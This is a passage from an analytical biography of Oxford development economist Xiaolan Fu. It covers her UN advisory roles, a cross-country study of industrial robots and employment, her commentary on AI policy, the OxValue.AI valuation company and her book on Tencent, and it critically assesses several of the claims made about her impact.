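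Oxford wrote this account for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that affects how much public money universities receive. Some of the account's larger claims are less secure. One is that Ghana's government acted on Fu's finding that universities and industry lacked links. As evidence of progress, Oxford reports that 50 firms in the second survey worked with universities, 19 more than in the first. That implies 31 in the first survey, but the 2014 report counted 19 in total. The figure of 31 may include firms that worked with research institutes. Either way, the project may not have caused the increase.

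Oxford also credits the project with shaping UN policy. In December 2014 Fu spoke at a UN meeting in New York held to prepare for the following year's conference on development finance in Addis Ababa. She said that most technological catching up had taken place in middle-income countries, and called for public and private finance suited to each stage of developing a technology. As evidence of the project's influence, Oxford quotes a commitment in the conference's final agreement to encourage cooperation between governments, firms and universities, but many people could have suggested that commitment.

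Stronger evidence comes from a UN official, who traced paragraph 70 of the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development directly to Fu's research and engagement. That paragraph launched the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, through which UN agencies, governments, scientists and companies share information about technology. But Oxford acknowledges that two UN bodies, UNCTAD and UNIDO, were already pressing for innovation to get higher priority. Oxford also counts the UN Technology Bank among the project's results, although the 2011 Istanbul Programme of Action had proposed the bank a year before the project began. Fu probably strengthened a case that others were already making.

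### Advisory posts

Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, appointed Fu to the ten-member group that supports the Technology Facilitation Mechanism. Oxford dates the appointment to 2015, but the United Nations' announcement, *Secretary-General Appoints Group to Support Technology Facilitation Mechanism* (2016), is dated 29 January 2016. The group advises UN agencies on an annual forum and on an online platform for finding technology programmes. According to IISD (2018), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, Ban's successor, António Guterres, replaced all but two of the original members in April 2018. The new group of ten did not include Fu.

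Her most specific contribution there was to the platform that the UN launched as 2030 Connect in July 2020. She led the working group that independently reviewed it, according to Oxford TMCD's *Facilitating access to technology for low-income countries, Prof Xiaolan Fu's contributions*. Oxford's account for the national assessment gives no example of anything the review changed.

Ban also appointed Fu to the council of the proposed Technology Bank for Least Developed Countries. The bank helps the world's poorest countries obtain and use technology and connects their researchers. The United Nations' *Technology Bank for Least Developed Countries moves closer to establishment* (2016) announced the council that May. Oxford dates Fu's appointment to 2017, by which time Ban had left office. The interim council met in July 2016 and drafted the bank's charter, and the bank began work in 2018, hosted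 by Turkey.

The council evaluates the bank's work and approves its budget. Guterres later reappointed Fu and commended her guidance and oversight during the bank's first years, according to the Oxford Department of International Development's *Xiaolan Fu reappointed to Council of UN Technology Bank*. The charter and budgets were the work of the whole council.

Fu is also on the Leadership Council of the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a UN-backed network of universities and research institutes whose president is the economist Jeffrey Sachs. UNCTAD's *Prof. Xiaolan Fu*, a biography written before her 2020 book came out, already lists this post. It also lists her as a member of a council on global economic transformation under the Nobel laureates Joseph Stiglitz and Michael Spence, and of an expert group for an OECD investment forum. Her consultancies listed there include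 work for the World Bank, the European Commission and the Chinese government. None of these entries mentions a specific decision or document she influenced.

In spring 2025 Fu joined the High-level Advisory Board on Economic and Social Affairs, which the UN set up in 2018. Its members advise the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) on emerging issues and suggest research topics, including subjects for the department's main reports, according to Green Templeton College's *Congratulations Xiaolan Fu*. The board met in New York in October 2025 to discuss the future of sustainable development. On 4 November, UN DESA's *HLAB* page featured an article in which Fu said she was confident that the UN would last another 80 years. The department noted that the views were her own.

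## Automation, AI and new posts, 2020 to 2026

Fu's team had designed the app it tested in Bangladesh for people with little money or schooling. Manufacturers, by contrast, develop most industrial robots for factories in rich countries, where labour is expensive. Fu's early research on China's exports suggests why this might matter to poorer countries. China had created millions of jobs by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and robots that can do the same work weaken the advantage of low wages.

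### Robots and jobs in 74 economies

Robots can both replace workers and create jobs. A robot that welds car doors does the work of several welders, but if it makes cars cheaper, people may buy more cars or spend the savings on other things, and employers hire to meet that demand. Most research on which effect is larger covered rich countries, and the results conflicted. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots had reduced employment and wages in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment across 17 developed countries over much the same period, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

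Fu, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion of industrial robotics and inclusive growth*, extended the comparison to developing countries. The first-named Fu is Xiaoqing Fu of the University of Macau, and Xiaolan Fu was the corresponding author. They combined yearly counts of robots in 45 high-income and 29 developing economies with labour statistics for 2004 to 2016, and estimated:

Yᵢₜ = α + β · ln(Rᵢₜ) + δ · Cᵢₜ + cᵢ + yₜ + εᵢₜ

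Y is an outcome in country i and year t, such as the employment rate, and R is the number of robots there. C stands for other influences, such as trade and population. The term cᵢ removes whatever is constant about a country, and yₜ removes whatever happened everywhere in a given year. α is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. β then measures whether an outcome changed more in countries where the number of robots grew faster.

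Because R enters as a logarithm, a doubling of robots is associated with a change of about 0.69β. The table gives that change, first for robots in place in the same year and then for those in place a year earlier. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Change that goes with twice as many robots | Rich, same year | Rich, year before | Developing, same year | Developing, year before |
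|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker (%) | 1.3* | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | 1.0* | 0.9* | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Labour's share of GDP (percentage points) | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.3 | −25.2* |
| Income inequality (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5* | 0.5* |

In rich countries, greater use of robots was associated with higher output per worker and more people in work. In developing countries, it had no detectable association with either, but was associated with slightly more unequal incomes. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to scale. China had more robots than any other country in 2016, but no developing economy was among the top 20 for robots per worker. They also argue, much as Fu had in 2011, that technology from rich countries suits places with plenty of capital and skilled labour.

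The 25-point fall in labour's share deserves no weight. It comes from only 19 observations, and it would mean that doubling the number of robots in a typical developing country cut labour's share of national income by more than half. Yet the abstract presents a lower labour share in developing economies as one of the main findings.

Other statements in the manuscript also go further than the estimates. Fu and colleagues write that 1 per cent more robots goes with 1.186 per cent more employment across all 74 economies, but their equation implies about 0.012 of a percentage point. They conclude that only people with middle or advanced education gained jobs in developing countries, although their own estimates also show a significant gain for people with basic education. They report higher inequality in both developing and rich countries. The evidence for developing countries is a higher Gini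 index, while for rich countries it is mainly that the richest fifth received a larger share of income and the poorest fifth a smaller one.

When Fu and colleagues repeated the estimates without China, Japan and South Korea, the employment results for developing countries were identical, down to the number of observations. Their finding on jobs in developing countries therefore evidently never included China, which had a fifth of all the robots in the sample and was by far the largest user of robots among those countries.

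Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a country with a booming economy tends to hire more people and buy more robots. Using the previous year's robot figures helps a little, but a boom usually lasts longer than a year. The study is reasonable evidence that robots did not cause mass unemployment in rich countries before 2017, but weaker evidence that they created jobs.

### Fu's position on AI

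Fu has written about AI for general readers in Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers. Its page on Fu lists two articles. The first, published on 8 March 2024, is about how lower-income economies can respond to technologies that do not suit their needs. She wrote the second, published on 1 April 2025, with Shamika Sirimanne, senior adviser to the head of UNCTAD. The Oxford department's profile of Fu also lists a *New York Times* article, *AI Will Transform the Global Economy, If Humans Let It*. The profile does not date this article but lists it between the other two, which suggests that it appeared in 2024 or early 2025.

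In the 2025 article, which the Taipei Times reprinted, Fu and Sirimanne argue that both markets and governments push AI towards replacing workers. Subsidies often reward technical merit, which tends to mean efficiency, and give too little weight to the effects on society. They want governments to support AI that assists workers, improves education and health care, or helps with climate change. They say ageing societies, for example, need household robots that can safely help people with daily life, but developers concentrate on robots that run, jump and avoid obstacles outdoors.

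They also want poorer countries to have wider access to AI. AI is getting cheaper (their example is the Chinese start-up DeepSeek), but many countries lack the infrastructure and skills to use it. They propose that developing countries work together on systems suited to their circumstances, and that the UN help set common rules and build digital infrastructure.

Only part of this is based on Fu's research. The robot study supports the concern about inequality, but it found no overall loss of jobs. It also had no data on subsidies or on which robots replaced workers and which assisted them. The article cites the Bangladesh project as evidence for the benefits of access, but that project tested a video app and training rather than AI.

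The case for redirecting subsidies is therefore a judgement. The aim is sensible but hard to put into practice, because the same program may help one clerk work faster and make another redundant. Fu and Sirimanne also call artificial general intelligence overhyped and speculative, but the progress of general-purpose models has since made that view harder to defend.

In an article about a talk Fu gave in 2025, Ho describes a danger closer to Fu's early work. As automation becomes cheaper, production may return to rich countries, and poorer countries may lose the advantage of low wages. The article does not clearly separate Fu's points from Ho's, so this point may not be Fu's.

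### OxValue.AI

In June 2021 Fu and two colleagues launched OxValue.AI, a company that uses AI to estimate the value of patented inventions and technology start-ups. Fu chairs the company, which she co-founded with Diego Sánchez-Ancochea, then head of her department, and Yu Xiong of the University of Surrey, who became managing director.

A new technology is hard to price because it has no record of sales. Investors can hire experts or guess at future income, but in *OxValue.AI*, a presentation for WIPO, Fu objects that such methods are expensive, subjective and unsuited to early-stage technology. If investors cannot tell what an invention is worth, they may not pay to develop it. The company also aims to help poorer countries acquire technology, for instance by giving aid agencies a price to budget for.

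Its method came from a TMCD project, Valuation of Early-Stage Technology (VEST). *Calculating the value of technology start-ups* (2017) describes the project, which initially covered only information and communications technology. According to the Oxford Department of International Development's *New social enterprise offers affordable tech valuation tool to help innovators*, the researchers matched UK start-ups from the previous ten years with patents in their fields. They added data on markets and on how ready each technology was for use, then used statistics and machine learning to find how these factors related to value. The resulting model can estimate a price for an invention that nobody has yet bought.

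The department has published two figures for accuracy. At the launch it reported that the model explained about 85 per cent of the variation in value among the start-ups in its database, and more for newer ones. This measures how well the model fits the companies used to build it, which is an easier test than predicting the value of companies that were not used to build it.

The second figure comes closer to a real test. In 2022 the Oxford Department of International Development reported that OxValue.AI's valuations were more than 90 per cent accurate against actual transaction values in several industries, including medical devices and renewable energy. How impressive this is depends on how many deals the test covered and how close an estimate had to be to count as accurate. The test also covers only cases where somebody bought or invested, so it cannot show whether OxValue.AI correctly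 values inventions that have not found a backer, which are the ones it is mainly meant to help.

The company was highly commended in Oxford's Vice-Chancellor's Awards in 2025, according to Green Templeton College's *Highly commended in Vice-Chancellor’s awards*, and in two categories of the *Financial Times* group's PWM Wealth Tech Awards in April 2026. The UN also chose it from more than 900 applicants as one of 60 innovations to feature at its 2026 technology forum, according to the Oxford Department of International Development's *OxValue.AI wins awards and international recognition*. Fu advises UN DESA, the department that organises the forum.

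### The Tencent book

Fu's latest book, *China's 'everything online' company* (Fu, Yip and colleagues, 2026), is about Tencent, whose products include the messaging services QQ and WeChat, games, payments and cloud computing. Like *China's Path to Innovation*, in which she studied the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, it examines how Chinese companies reach the technological frontier. She wrote it with George Yip of Imperial College London, Xuechen Ding of Beijing Technology and Business University and Wei Wei of the University of Sussex. Cambridge University Press published it online on 1 May 2026.

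The research began in 2021. In *Innovation in the Platform Economy*, a set of slides on the interim results, Fu (2023) describes a survey sent to 30,000 Tencent employees. The team received 1,970 valid replies, kept 1,344 of them, and linked those to patents and personnel records. By May 2023 the team had also spoken to 57 people in interviews and a focus group, including 16 from the human resources department.

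The book sums up how Tencent works as OCEAN, which stands for openness, coopetition, empowerment, autonomy and attentiveness to stakeholders' needs. Coopetition here means that teams within the company both compete and cooperate. Autonomy includes Flowing Water, an internal job market that has let employees apply for posts elsewhere in Tencent since 2012.

WeChat illustrates several of these ideas. According to the chapter summaries on Cambridge Core, it came out of "horse racing", Tencent's practice of letting several teams develop similar products and compete for resources. It began in 2011 as a messaging app, and Tencent then added payments, a feed for sharing posts, and mini programs (small applications that run inside WeChat). The book attributes its success to close attention to users' needs and to Tencent letting outside businesses build services on it and share in the growth.

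Tencent is well known for internal competition, or "horse racing", but Fu and her co-authors argue that observers have overlooked the cooperation that goes with it. The survey's interim results offer some support. A combination of competition and cooperation was associated with more innovation by employees, but only cooperation was associated with higher-quality innovation. This does not rule out competition as a reason for WeChat's success, because a survey of individual employees is a poor way to explain a rare product that changes a whole company.

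Fu also reported that employees who had moved between teams applied for more patents, especially if they had chosen to move or had changed department. The benefit declined beyond a certain number of moves. Again, the direction of cause is uncertain, since an engineer with a strong record may find it easier to get another job in the company. Another weakness is that only 6.6 per cent of the employees sampled gave valid replies, and those who feel free and inventive at work may have been the most willing to answer.

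Fu chose Tencent partly because it had succeeded. The research does not compare Tencent with less successful companies, so it cannot show which practices caused that success. A failed competitor may also have run internal races and encouraged staff to move. The book is better evidence of how Tencent works than of what another company would gain by copying it.

It also extends Fu's earlier theory of the open national innovation system to individual companies. The final chapter proposes an "open corporate innovation system", in which a company does its own research but also relies on outside partners. In a related article in *Building High Involvement Work Systems in the Digital Era*, Wei and Fu (2026) examine whether Tencent's digital personnel tools give employees more say in their work.

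### Funding from Huawei and Tencent

The Oxford Department of International Development lists Huawei and Tencent among the funders of the centre Fu founded, alongside public bodies such as the ESRC and the European Commission. It does not give the amounts or say what each funder paid for.

The Technology and Management Centre for Development (TMCD) states that Huawei funded VEST, the project behind OxValue.AI's method. The work started in spring 2016, according to the centre's *New TMCD researchers begin research collaboration with Huawei Technologies*. In January 2019 Oxford decided to refuse new funding from Huawei, citing public concern about British partnerships with the company, but let existing projects continue.

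Tencent supported a forum on innovation that TMCD hosted with other institutions in November 2021, according to a company press release, PR Newswire's *Scholars Discuss Green Innovation and Inclusive Development* (2021). It is unclear from the release whether that support was financial. The Technology and Management Centre for Development's page about the Tencent research, *Innovation and Catch-up in Platform Economy (ICPE) project*, lists no funder, and the publisher's summaries of the book do not mention funding, so these sources do not establish whether Tencent paid for the research. The company's cooperation still clearly mattered, because the team surveyed its staff and used its personnel records.

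### New posts in 2024

Fu led TMCD until May 2024, when Amir Lebdioui took over, according to the Oxford Department of Economics. Lebdioui studies industrial policy, low-carbon innovation and biodiversity-based development. Later that year the centre became the Technology and Industrialisation for Development Centre (TIDE). The Oxford Department of International Development's *TMCD becomes TIDE* lists three programmes, on technology transfer and innovation, industrial policy, and biodiversity and innovation. The technology transfer programme continues Fu's main subject, and the biodiversity programme reflects Lebdioui's interests.

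Also in 2024, the university appointed Fu director of Oxford Advanced Research Centres (OARC). OARC wholly owns the Oxford Suzhou Centre for Advanced Research (OSCAR), which does research in engineering and the physical sciences in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai.

She remains Professor of Technology and International Development and a fellow of Green Templeton College, and is founding director of TIDE. She teaches quantitative research methods and an optional course on technology and industrialisation in developing countries. She also holds an honorary chair at the University of Malaya and a visiting fellowship at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

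### Honours

Fu has been a Fellow of the Academy of Social Sciences, a British body that elects leading social scientists, since at least November 2021. In 2021 she won a Scientific Breakthrough Award from Falling Walls, a Berlin foundation. Her profile lists awards for research papers from the Emerald Literati Network in 2012, the European Academy of Management in 2017 and the European Academy of International Business in 2018, and a CFA Institute research award in 2019. She received the Mulan Award for contributions to science, technology or engineering in 2023, the Outstanding Chinese Women in Public Sector Award in 2024 and the Most Achieved Chinese Award in 2025.
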